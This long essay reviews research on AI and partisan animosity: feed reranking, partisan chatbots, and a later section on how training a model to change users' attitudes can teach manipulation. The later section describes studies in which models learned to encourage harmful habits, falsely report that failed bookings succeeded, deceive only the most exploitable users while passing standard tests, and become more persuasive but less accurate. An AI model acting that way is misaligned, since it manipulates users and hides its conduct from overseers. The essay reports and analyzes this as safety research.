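- willingness to back undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
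- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- a partisan slant in judging politicized facts

In the first of three studies, human coders rated how strongly political posts promoted these attitudes, and they agreed closely (reliability was 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement). An experiment then tested different versions of a prepared feed on 1,380 Democrats and Republicans. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, moving the worst posts down reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them with other posts reduced it by 0.20. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread. In Kim and colleagues' later sample it was about 24 degrees for warmth towards the other party, so 0.25 would be roughly six degrees.) A third version left the posts in place behind content warnings, but Jia and colleagues don't report that it reduced animosity.

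In the second study, the language model GPT-4 rated the posts instead of human coders, using a separate prompt for each of the eight attitudes. The sum of a post's eight scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings. The third study repeated the feed experiment with 558 people, using the model's scores in place of the coders', and moving posts down again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations.

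GPT-4 scores each post, and the system uses those scores to rank posts. The researchers asked participants for thermometer ratings to test whether the method worked, but they never fed the ratings back into the algorithm. The ranking follows a rule about content, which the designers chose for its expected effect on attitudes. If users grew more hostile, the system would keep scoring posts the same way until someone changed the prompts.

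The method also seemed to have few drawbacks for platforms. Moving or removing posts didn't reduce participants' engagement or their ratings of the experience, and participants didn't see it as a threat to free speech. But researchers had put together the feed, so participants had less reason to care about a missing post than if it had come from someone they followed.

### A week on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tried the method on people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation. (*Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed as it loaded, sent it to the researchers' server and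 displayed it in a new order about three seconds later. Outside researchers had previously depended on platforms for this kind of experiment, so the extension may turn out to matter as much as the result.

A language model checked each political post for the same eight factors and counted it as polarizing if it expressed at least four. In the first three days, when nobody's feed changed, about a third of the posts participants viewed were political, and a third of those were polarizing, or roughly one in ten of all posts viewed.

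For the next seven days, the researchers ran two experiments side by side. In one, with 727 people, they moved polarizing posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, they added polarizing posts to the treatment group's feeds, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to each person's politics. The control groups kept the feeds X gave them.

People who saw fewer polarizing posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys shown inside the feed, the effects were slightly larger, at 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. The researchers found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans.

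These shifts are small and have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect at the end of the week runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to three years of growth in American affective polarization. That gives a sense of scale, but the national trend built up over years and has lasted, whereas they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended.

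The two effects are also surprisingly close in size, given that the first treatment cut exposure to polarizing posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Perhaps a few more attacks on the other side do a lot of harm even in a feed that already has plenty of them. Or the similarity may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals are compatible with quite different effects.

Neither treatment measurably changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked and reshared, which might be the finding a platform cares about most. Jia and colleagues found much the same in their artificial feed. A company could apparently run the milder ranking without losing much business, although the study was too small to rule out modest losses. Users might also enjoy it more in the moment. In the surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer polarizing posts rated their anger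 about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

There is good evidence that the ranking itself caused these effects. The researchers assigned people at random, and 74% of participants reported that the extension had no noticeable effect on their experience, so few of them could have been answering to please the researchers. It is less clear whether the effects would hold at other times or for other people, because the experiment took place during the 2024 presidential campaign and included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and who agreed to use X only in a web browser.

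### Chatbots that speak for a party

One might expect a chatbot to be more powerful than a feed, because it writes its own messages and can fit them to the reader, while a feed can only rearrange what other people have written. Kim and colleagues tested their suspicion that political conversation reduces hostility most when it breaks the expected link between party and opinion, for instance when a Republican turns out to agree with a Democrat about tariffs.

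This is hard to test with human partners, because people from the other party usually disagree. A chatbot can take any combination of party and opinion, so the researchers could vary the two independently in a two-by-two design. In September 2025, each of the 1,983 participants wrote a short statement of their position on the issue they had picked. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, replied in its assigned role, and the participant and chatbot exchanged up to four rounds of messages.

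Kim and colleagues compared the other participants with those who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, because people have that kind of political conversation most often. The table gives changes in degrees relative to that group. A tilde marks a figure calculated by subtracting one published estimate from another.

| Chatbot's role | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Gap between them | Gap at follow-up |
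|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −2.28 | ~ +0.8 | −3.12 | −0.63 |
| Other party, agrees | −1.03 | +4.27 | −5.29 | −1.23 |
| Other party, disagrees | ~ −0.7 | +2.28 | −3.02 | −1.75 |

All three immediate falls in the gap are statistically significant. When a chatbot from people's own party disagreed with them, about three-quarters of the fall came from people feeling less warmly towards their own side.

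The disagreement effects are less certain than they appear. Among the 1,456 people who correctly identified the chatbot's stance, the effect of a disagreeing chatbot from the other party shrank to 1.81 degrees and was no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suspect that the original effect partly reflects the instruction to stay civil. Only 54% of the people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them noticed the disagreement.

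Only the disagreeing versions of the chatbot were also given a paragraph on how people misjudge the two parties, with examples such as Democrats who support stricter immigration policies, and told to correct this misperception. So the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of hearing disagreement from the effect of learning that the parties are more varied than people think.

The evidence is strongest for agreement from the other party, which reduced the gap by 6.7 degrees among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans, with an effect that persisted across topics. Disagreement from one's own party had a clear effect only among Democrats. After an opposing chatbot agreed with them, people also placed the two parties about ten points closer together on the issue, on a 100-point scale, but they didn't become more moderate themselves.

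Almost all of these effects had faded when 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, which Kim and colleagues presented as an unrelated study. None of the differences in warmth or in the gap was distinguishable from zero. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue, which was the only effect that clearly lasted. Kim and colleagues treat the immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change, and suggest that repeated conversations might be needed. They didn't test this, and there is reason to doubt that people would come back. Participants in every other group were less satisfied, less willing to have such a discussion again, and less trusting of AI afterwards than those whose own party's chatbot had agreed with them.

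A company would also have trouble turning this experiment into a product because the treatment depended on the chatbot presenting a partisan identity. Its first message had to say that it agreed or disagreed "from the viewpoint of many" Democrats or Republicans. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to volunteer political opinions, and OpenAI's models are supposed to be objective by default. A general-purpose chatbot that opened a conversation as a Republican would normally break such rules, unless a user or business customer had asked for the role.

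The chatbot's claims may also have been inaccurate. Kim and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so the chatbot said that many Republicans agreed with the participant, whatever the participant had written. A Democrat who wanted to ban assault-style rifles would have heard that many Republicans agreed with her, whether or not they did. Participants seem to have noticed a problem, since on average they rated the chatbot's portrayal of its party below the midpoint for accuracy when it broke with expectations. The largest effect in the study may therefore be partly due to a claim that an honest chatbot couldn't make, like the invented statistic in the portrait of the likeable hunter.

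A chatbot may be able to achieve a similar effect without the pretense. The results of Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that accurate information about what Republicans think, including how much they disagree among themselves, may itself reduce hostility, and a chatbot can give that information without speaking for anyone. Kim and colleagues describe their chatbot as a research tool for isolating a mechanism, and they didn't compare it with a neutral one, so it is unclear how much of the warming depends on the pretense.

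### Politer and further apart on Reddit

These experiments were all designed to change feelings. Most chatbots aren't, but they might still affect political hostility because people use them to write posts and comments. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in nearly 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

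Political talk changes with the seasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Wang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier:

> estimated effect = (after − before, winter of 2022–23) − (after − before, winter of 2021–22)

They measured political slant and hostility separately, though people often lump the two together. To measure slant, they compared the phrases in each comment with those that Democrats and Republicans had used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counted as liberal and "voter ID laws" as conservative. To measure hostility, they used one model that predicts how toxic a reader would find a comment and another that scores how close the comment's wording is to the word "hate."

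Liberal-leaning users wrote more liberal comments and conservative-leaning users wrote more conservative ones, but hostility and toxicity fell in both groups. Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever they are responding to. Replies that looked machine-assisted shifted towards the stance of the comment above them, which pushes the two sides apart on a forum where people mostly reply to their own side. The models' polite tone could explain why hostility didn't rise as well.

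The pattern is plausible, and a useful reminder that disagreement and hostility don't always go together. But the changes are small. Slant shifted by 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, and toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues describe the shift in slant as enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but such a small shift changes the ranking that much only because so many comments have nearly the same score.

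The slant score may also partly reflect writing style rather than political position. Users who seemed to be relying on ChatGPT wrote longer comments, and a longer, more formal comment may contain more of the phrases that politicians use, even if its author's position has not changed.

The evidence on sycophancy depends on telling machine-assisted comments from human ones. Wang and colleagues couldn't observe who had used ChatGPT, so they ran a detector and treated the 30% of comments that it rated least human as machine-assisted. They got similar results with cutoffs of 10% and 50%. But it is hard to believe that people used ChatGPT for half the comments on a forum in the first three months after its release, so the label may partly capture a style of writing.

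An observational study like this can show that writing on a forum changed at a certain time by more than the previous year's pattern would predict. Attributing the change to ChatGPT also requires assuming that the two winters would otherwise have followed the same course, but the United States held midterm elections on November 8, 2022, and had none the year before. People may calm down after an election, and the resulting drop in hostility would look just like an effect of ChatGPT's launch. Wang and colleagues checked for other events by repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no similar effect. These checks considerably strengthen their finding on political slant, but they don't describe any such checks for hostility.

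Wang and colleagues say that text alone can't show whether anyone's beliefs or feelings changed. Yet they use the term "affective polarization" for the tone of comments, which differs from the warmth a feeling thermometer measures because people can write politely to opponents they despise. Conservatives' hostility fell by almost the same amount in replies to other conservatives (0.0058) as in replies to liberals (0.0055). If they had come to dislike their opponents less, we would expect a larger change in their replies to liberals. The forum seems to have become more polite overall.

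### Does less animosity make people more democratic?

Almost everyone who wants warmer thermometer ratings wants them for their possible political effects. Jia and colleagues worry that animosity weakens a country's will to deal with its problems, and Piccardi and colleagues worry that it endangers trust in democratic institutions. The hope is that people who dislike their opponents less will also be less willing to cheat them out of an election or excuse violence against them.

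Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested whether reducing polarization also reduces anti-democratic attitudes. They used short online exercises that were known to reduce polarization. According to Scientific American, one exercise had people think about a friend from the opposing party, and another corrected exaggerated ideas of how extreme the other side's views are. The study had 8,385 participants, enough to detect fairly small effects. The exercises reduced polarization but did not reduce support for undemocratic candidates, willingness to sacrifice democratic principles, or support for political violence.

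The exercise on exaggerated ideas is especially relevant to chatbots because an even-handed model could do much the same by answering questions accurately. The result suggests that such answers could warm people's feelings without a partisan persona, but that warmer feelings might not change anything else.

In 2023, the political scientists Broockman, Kalla and Westwood also reported reducing hostility to the other party with little or no corresponding effect on democratic norms. Kim and colleagues found no effect of the chatbot conversations on participants' answers about violence or undemocratic practices, either right afterward or at the follow-up.

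These findings are surprising given surveys in which hostile partisans also tend to be less committed to democratic rules, but that correlation can arise without either attitude causing the other. Someone who fears that the country is slipping away from people like her might both hate the other party and lose patience with elections. An exercise that reduced her hatred would not remove the fear. Hostility can also come from commitment to democracy, as when a voter dislikes a party because she believes it tried to overturn an election. If people's reasons for hostility differ this much, reducing it could strengthen some people's commitment to democracy and weaken others', and the average might not change.

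Voelkel and colleagues designed the 2024 megastudy to account for the possibility that partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes need different solutions. They tested 25 treatments, collected through an open call, and measured their effects on each problem separately. This is a better way to choose a treatment than picking the one that produces the most warmth and assuming it will also reduce anti-democratic attitudes. Kim and colleagues summarize the earlier research as showing that treatments that reduce polarization often fail to change support for undemocratic practices.

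It is therefore easy to read too much into the name of the score used in the feed experiments. Jia and colleagues' model rates whether a *post* promotes anti-democratic attitudes, adding hostility, violence and distrust into one number. Piccardi and colleagues then measured whether *readers* felt warmer, angrier or sadder. Seeing fewer posts that excuse political violence might make people less inclined to excuse it, but a feeling thermometer doesn't measure that.

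### Why animosity may matter anyway

Some of the null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most people already reject violence and cheating. Kim and colleagues point out that their participants' answers clustered near the bottom of the scales, rarely above 20 out of 100, which leaves even an excellent treatment little room to reduce support. Average support is also a poor guide to the risk of political violence, because a few people are enough to carry it out. A conversation that calmed one dangerous person in a thousand would matter a great deal, but a survey of this size would not detect the effect.

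The treatments also changed feelings only slightly. A participant who rated the other party at 27 degrees might have rated it at 31 after talking to an agreeable opponent, and was probably back near 27 a month later. Such a small, brief change would be unlikely to alter her view of elections. Americans' dislike of the other party grew over decades, and an equally long decline might change what a short exercise can't. Experiments of this kind can't rule that out, but they don't show that a long decline would help either, so anyone who makes this argument is still relying mostly on correlations.

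Animosity might also harm democracy through politicians. Suppose that every voter in a district supports fair elections but loathes the other party. Their representative may still refuse to compromise on a budget because she fears losing her primary, and a survey of the voters' democratic principles would not detect the problem. Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, therefore review the consequences for elections and the functioning of government as well as violations of democratic rules. An experiment on one person's feelings can't test how animosity affects politicians, because that effect depends on what millions of voters reward.

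Most of the evidence is also American and may not apply elsewhere. In a country with many parties, researchers have to decide which parties to compare. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a study in nine democracies that measured the gap between how people rated their own party and the party they liked least. Someone who rated them 90 and 10 would score 80. A chatbot meant to lower that score would have to improve people's feelings towards the party they like least, but in some countries that party may be a threat to democracy, and people may have good reasons to feel hostile towards it.

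The case for reducing partisan animosity needs the least additional evidence when it makes no claims about democratic norms. Jia and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 80% of both parties' members were concerned that the country was growing more divided. Many of them have relatives, colleagues and neighbors on the other side, and would rather not despise them or be despised. People who saw fewer polarizing posts on X for a week reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, and ended up slightly warmer towards the other party. A platform could reasonably offer that to its users as a benefit in itself. To claim that showing fewer polarizing posts also protects elections, it would have to measure people's support for fair elections, and measure it again some months later.

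## Why can rewarding attitude change teach a model to manipulate?

In the depolarization experiments, researchers decided how a chatbot would behave or how a feed would rank posts, and then measured how people felt. With an attitude reward, the developer instead decides which ratings it wants, and training reinforces whatever replies produce them. The model can therefore learn to manipulate people, influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning, without anyone having planned it.

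### Three replies to one question

Take the Democrat from the earlier example, who rates Democrats at 80 degrees and Republicans at 25. This time she asks which party is to blame for Congress doing so little about gun violence. Suppose the model can write three replies:

- The balanced reply sets out what each party has proposed and what each has blocked, with sources.
- The flattering reply describes Republicans who worked on gun-safety bills and leaves out the ones who voted those bills down. Every sentence in it is true.
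- The souring reply dwells on times when Democrats had the votes to act and didn't, and hardly mentions Republicans.

Here are some invented ratings after each reply. The reward is the fall in the gap between the two ratings, which started at 55.

| Reply | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80 | 27 | 53 | 2 |
| Flattering | 80 | 31 | 49 | 6 |
| Souring | 71 | 25 | 46 | 9 |

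The souring reply earns the highest reward only because it makes her feel less warmly towards her own party. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, disagreement from people's own side mostly had the same effect.

Training shifts the model toward the souring reply gradually. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each reply's reward with the average and make above-average replies more likely. Suppose the model starts out writing the balanced reply 80% of the time, the flattering one 15% and the souring one 5%. The average reward is then 2.95, so the balanced reply is below average and the other two are above it. The flattering reply spreads first because the model already writes it more often than the souring one. But as the balanced reply disappears and the souring one becomes more common, the average passes 6, the flattering reply's reward, and the flattering reply starts to decline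 too.

A developer who noticed this could reward only warmth towards Republicans. The three rewards would then be 2, 6 and 0, and training would replace the previous bad reply with another, the flattering one.

I chose numbers that make the balanced reply lose, but with other numbers it could win. If accurate information improves people's attitudes, as the results of Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest, training would favor it, but only while it got the best ratings. For any topic or type of user where leaving information out got better ratings, the same training would teach the model to leave it out.

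### Changing the rating without changing the feeling

The reward depends on what the user enters in a survey, and that can change while her feelings stay the same. Suppose a fourth reply repeats the balanced one and adds a closing line saying that this chatbot is part of a project to help Americans get along and that its makers hope she feels a little warmer now. The line doesn't change how she feels, but she is polite, so she rates Republicans at 38 instead of 27. The gap is then 42 and the reward is 13, more than any of the other replies earned.

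Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss this problem under the name feedback tampering, where an AI system gets the user to give feedback that raises its reward without making the user any better off. They also describe a way to spot such problems in advance, the causal influence diagram, which maps what affects what. A system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For an attitude reward, at least two such paths exist:

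> reply → how the user feels → her survey answer → reward
>
> reply → what she thinks the survey is for → her survey answer → reward

The developer wants only the upper path, and only when it works through true beliefs, since false beliefs about Republicans can change her feelings just as true ones can. The reward uses the same measure for every path, so training can favor one path over another only for how far it moves that measure.

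A reply can also affect who answers the second survey. If the angriest users leave before taking it and the developer counts only completed surveys, a reply that drives them away will raise the average. The developer can fix this fairly easily, for instance by counting a missing answer as no improvement. Politeness in users' answers is harder to deal with. A different organization could send the survey weeks later to weaken the connection between the chatbot and the rating, but fewer people would answer, and other events could have changed their attitudes in the meantime.

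### Four ways to describe manipulation

Researchers don't agree on how to define manipulation by AI systems. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each axis applies to the flattering reply.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. In most systems, the incentive to influence people is a side effect. For example, a recommender system trained to get clicks may get more of them by making its users' tastes more predictable. When the reward is for changing attitudes, influencing people is the whole task. This incentive doesn't prove that a model will manipulate anyone, because it may never try manipulation during training. A model can also manipulate without the incentive, by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

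Intent is about whether the system reliably acts on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They stress that ascribing intent doesn't imply the system has a mind or excuse its designers. One possible test is whether the system adapts when its usual method stops working. If the developer displayed the missing votes beside every flattering reply, and the retrained model started leaving out something else, that would look a lot like intent. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it.

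Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, since they would call the influence persuasion if she knew about it and agreed to it. A notice saying "This chatbot aims to reduce hostility between the parties" would therefore help, but the Democrat still wouldn't know which votes the reply left out. The developer might not know either, because the model learned the method in training and nobody wrote it down.

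Harm is the most political of the four. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors by exploiting people's inertia, and many would call that a good result. Some researchers go too far when they avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, because software that chooses the order of math exercises must change what students believe to be useful. People will also disagree about whether six degrees of extra warmth harm the Democrat, particularly if the missing votes would have mattered to her.

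An attitude reward guarantees only the incentive. To investigate the other three, the developer would have to study what the trained model writes and what users understand about it.

### When the system can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why a developer can't easily settle the matter by asking users whether they are happy with the change. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but the paper's mathematical model lets them change over time, including through the AI system's actions. In this model, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal strategy under it changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing.

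In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob values seeing one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the gains outweigh the initial loss by the third step, so the best strategy is to convert him. Bob ends up satisfied, although he would have refused at the start.

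Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's, at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's, at the end | Ignores any objections they had before the system changed them |
| Initial | The person's, at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
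| Natural shifts | The person's, as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's, at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's, for the next step only | Allows quick forms of influence and limits what the system can do |
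| Privileged | That of one set of preferences the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person the system could bring about | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An attitude target isn't on this list because it rewards the change itself, not anyone's opinion of it. But the list shows what happens if the developer adds a survey question about consent. Asking the Democrat afterwards whether she is glad to feel warmer relies on her final judgment, and she may be very glad even if the flattering reply misled her. Asking her beforehand relies on her initial judgment. That protects her from changes she would hate, but it also lets her refuse, out of hostility, a conversation that might have given her good reasons to feel warmer.

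The last objective in the table would require both the hostile and the warmer version of her to prefer the conversation to no conversation at all. I find this the most attractive of the eight for political attitudes, since neither version would object to the conversation. But the people with the most animosity are probably the least likely to agree to it, so a chatbot that followed this objective might reach only people who hardly need it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

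### Why looking further ahead increases the incentive

A system's horizon is how far into the future its training counts rewards. A chatbot trained on one rating per conversation has a short horizon. If the developer instead trains it on the sum of a user's ratings over a year, the horizon is much longer, and some new strategies become worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for this. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since no system can make someone dependent on it in a single message. It also leaves more time for influence to increase the reward. Suppose an honest chatbot earns 2 points per conversation. Another earns nothing for three conversations while it wins the user's trust, then earns 6 points per conversation by exploiting that trust. The honest chatbot leads 8 points to 6 after four conversations, but trails 10 to 12 after five and falls further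 behind after that.

They prove a general version of this for a simplified case with two possible sets of preferences, predictable effects and no way to reverse the change. If the long-run average reward is higher with the influence than without it, influence becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in bringing about the change is lost only once, so it matters less as the number of later steps grows.

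But shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the platform less later, so only a system with a long horizon would learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, training a chatbot on single conversations doesn't penalize flattery that users will see through next week.

Adding up changes from many conversations would favor warmth that fades. Suppose the developer rewards the rise in warmth towards Republicans during each conversation. If the warmth lasts, each conversation starts where the previous one ended, so the total reward is the last rating minus the first. The Democrat started at 25, so her total can't exceed 75. If the warmth wears off between conversations, the chatbot can earn the same 6 points every time, and 20 conversations bring in 120 points while she ends up where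 she began. The developer could reward only the change between the first rating and one taken a year later, but a year of news would affect that rating far more than the chatbot did.

Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender with a long horizon and a goal close to depolarization. The recommender earned a reward only when users clicked on moderate political content. With far-right users, it learned to try a range of content first, then to recommend right-wing material until the users were likely enough to click on something milder. It took a similarly gradual approach with far-left users. By the end, the simulated population was much more moderate, though users clicked less and left more often than with a recommender rewarded for any click.

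Nobody programmed the gradual steering, but Sparr wrote the equations for how the simulated users' opinions would change, and gradual steering works under those equations. The simulation shows that this kind of training can find such a strategy where one exists. It isn't evidence that real people would respond the same way, and it tracked political positions rather than hostility.

### What models learned from user feedback

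Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when users supply the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, then repeated the process with new conversations.

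They tried four kinds of conversation, and harmful behavior appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- With users who wanted support for a destructive habit such as drug use, the model learned to encourage them.
- With users who wanted to book a ticket when the booking tool had failed, it learned to claim success.
- With users who were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the bad consequences.
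- With users who asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.

In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from hints in their background information and behaved properly with nearly everyone else, which kept its approval up in both groups. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. If a depolarizing chatbot learned to mislead only the users who were easiest to mislead, an average over all its conversations might also hide the problem. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations would have many such hints about their users.

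Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning the trained model wrote before answering. In it, the model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, often while proposing to deceive the user. This is weak evidence about how the model works, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer. But the result is uncomfortable for a project that would be publicly justified on the grounds that warmer feelings are good for people.

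The experiment has limits. The researchers simulated the users and set them up to reward bad behavior, and they themselves call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. When they tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly, so the argument about horizons still rests mainly on theory. The models are also small and old by now, but I doubt that newer, larger ones would be much safer. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters and attribute it to the feedback, which a more capable model would exploit better.

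A thumbs up also differs from a thermometer rating because it is at least a judgment of the reply, so a user who feels insulted or talked down to can penalize the model. She can't do that with a thermometer rating, which measures how she feels about Republicans.

### More persuasive, less accurate

In a 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues with real people, a reward model picked the reply it predicted would shift a person's opinion most. To check how this affected accuracy, the researchers had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

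The table gives the changes in percentage points for several comparisons in the study.

| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with a reward model picking replies, against the same models without it | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models that imitated persuasive conversations, against the same models without that training | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
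| A model told to use fabricated information, against the same model told to use information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The experiment in the top row comes closest to rewarding attitude change. Selecting for persuasion made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, though nobody had asked for falsehoods. But the reward model only selected among replies the chatbot would have written anyway, and fully training the chatbot on that reward could change its replies much more. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is large but harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have changed many things between them.

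The evidence suggests that the models learned to make more claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to help. The model told to fabricate was no more persuasive, and after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones added to persuasion.

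So the loss of accuracy looks like a by-product, and a developer might be able to forbid false claims without losing much persuasion. But the reward model's score included nothing to protect accuracy. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

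A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They prompted commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to argue for British policy positions by providing information. Human persuaders argued for the same positions in text chats, with cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved people's agreement, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

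| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who had practiced against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research, but they still lost to the AI, apparently because it wrote so much more. Their messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

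These models were following instructions, not being rewarded for changing anyone's attitudes. A developer who added that reward would start with a system that already out-argues world champions in text. Users could hardly check 300 words of claims in the time it takes to reply, which matters a great deal if the claims become less reliable as the model gets more persuasive.

### Persuasion is not depolarization

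None of these experiments trained a model on people's thermometer ratings, so they are indirect evidence about a reward for reducing hostility. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, and the methods that change it may not be the ones that change feelings. Deep canvassing is a method of sympathetic conversation in which people exchange personal experiences. In the 2025 study, models told to use it were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but it might work better for making someone like her opponents.

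The loss of accuracy could also differ. A model that has to defend an assigned policy will sometimes run out of good evidence for it. A model trying to reduce hostility can often use the truth, because people tend to exaggerate how extreme the other party is. Its accuracy might even improve at first, as it learns that correcting such mistakes raises its reward. But if a user's beliefs were already accurate and she still disliked the other party, the model could raise its reward further only by other means, some of them misleading.

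Effects on policy opinions may also last longer. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month, whereas the warmth in Kim and colleagues' study had mostly vanished. Such small, brief changes in warmth could make a depolarization reward less dangerous, or they could lead a developer to train harder for lasting ones. The case against such a reward relies on the general mechanism and on what happened with similar rewards, which I think is enough to expect trouble but not to predict how much.

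### Why aiming for no change fails too

If rewarding attitude change is risky, a developer might instead reward a model for leaving attitudes unchanged. Stray warns against this zero-change target. He has in mind a real case from early 2024, when conversations about politics with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

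Suppose a model is penalized for such shifts, and a voter who is 60% likely to support a candidate asks it about his record on housing. An accurate summary would lower her support to 50%, while a vague reply would leave it at 60%, so the model receives a 10-point penalty for the summary and none for the vague reply. If she mentions halfway through the conversation that she has just read a damning and correct news report about him, the highest-scoring reply is one that talks her out of believing it. Stray warns that such a machine might even lie to stop her from changing her mind.

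He connects this to an older problem in robotics. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot penalized for any change to its surroundings would also resist changes it didn't cause, including those that people make.

A developer could avoid part of this problem by measuring change against a comparison group instead of against the user's earlier answer. If similar voters who didn't use the chatbot also read the news report and moved to 50%, training would no longer reward the model for resisting the report. But it would still reward the model for withholding good reasons, such as an accurate summary of the report, from someone who hadn't read it, because any effect of that summary would count as the chatbot's. A group average would also miss opposite shifts that cancel out, as the shifts in ChatGPT's answers to Democrats and Republicans largely did in the Princeton study.

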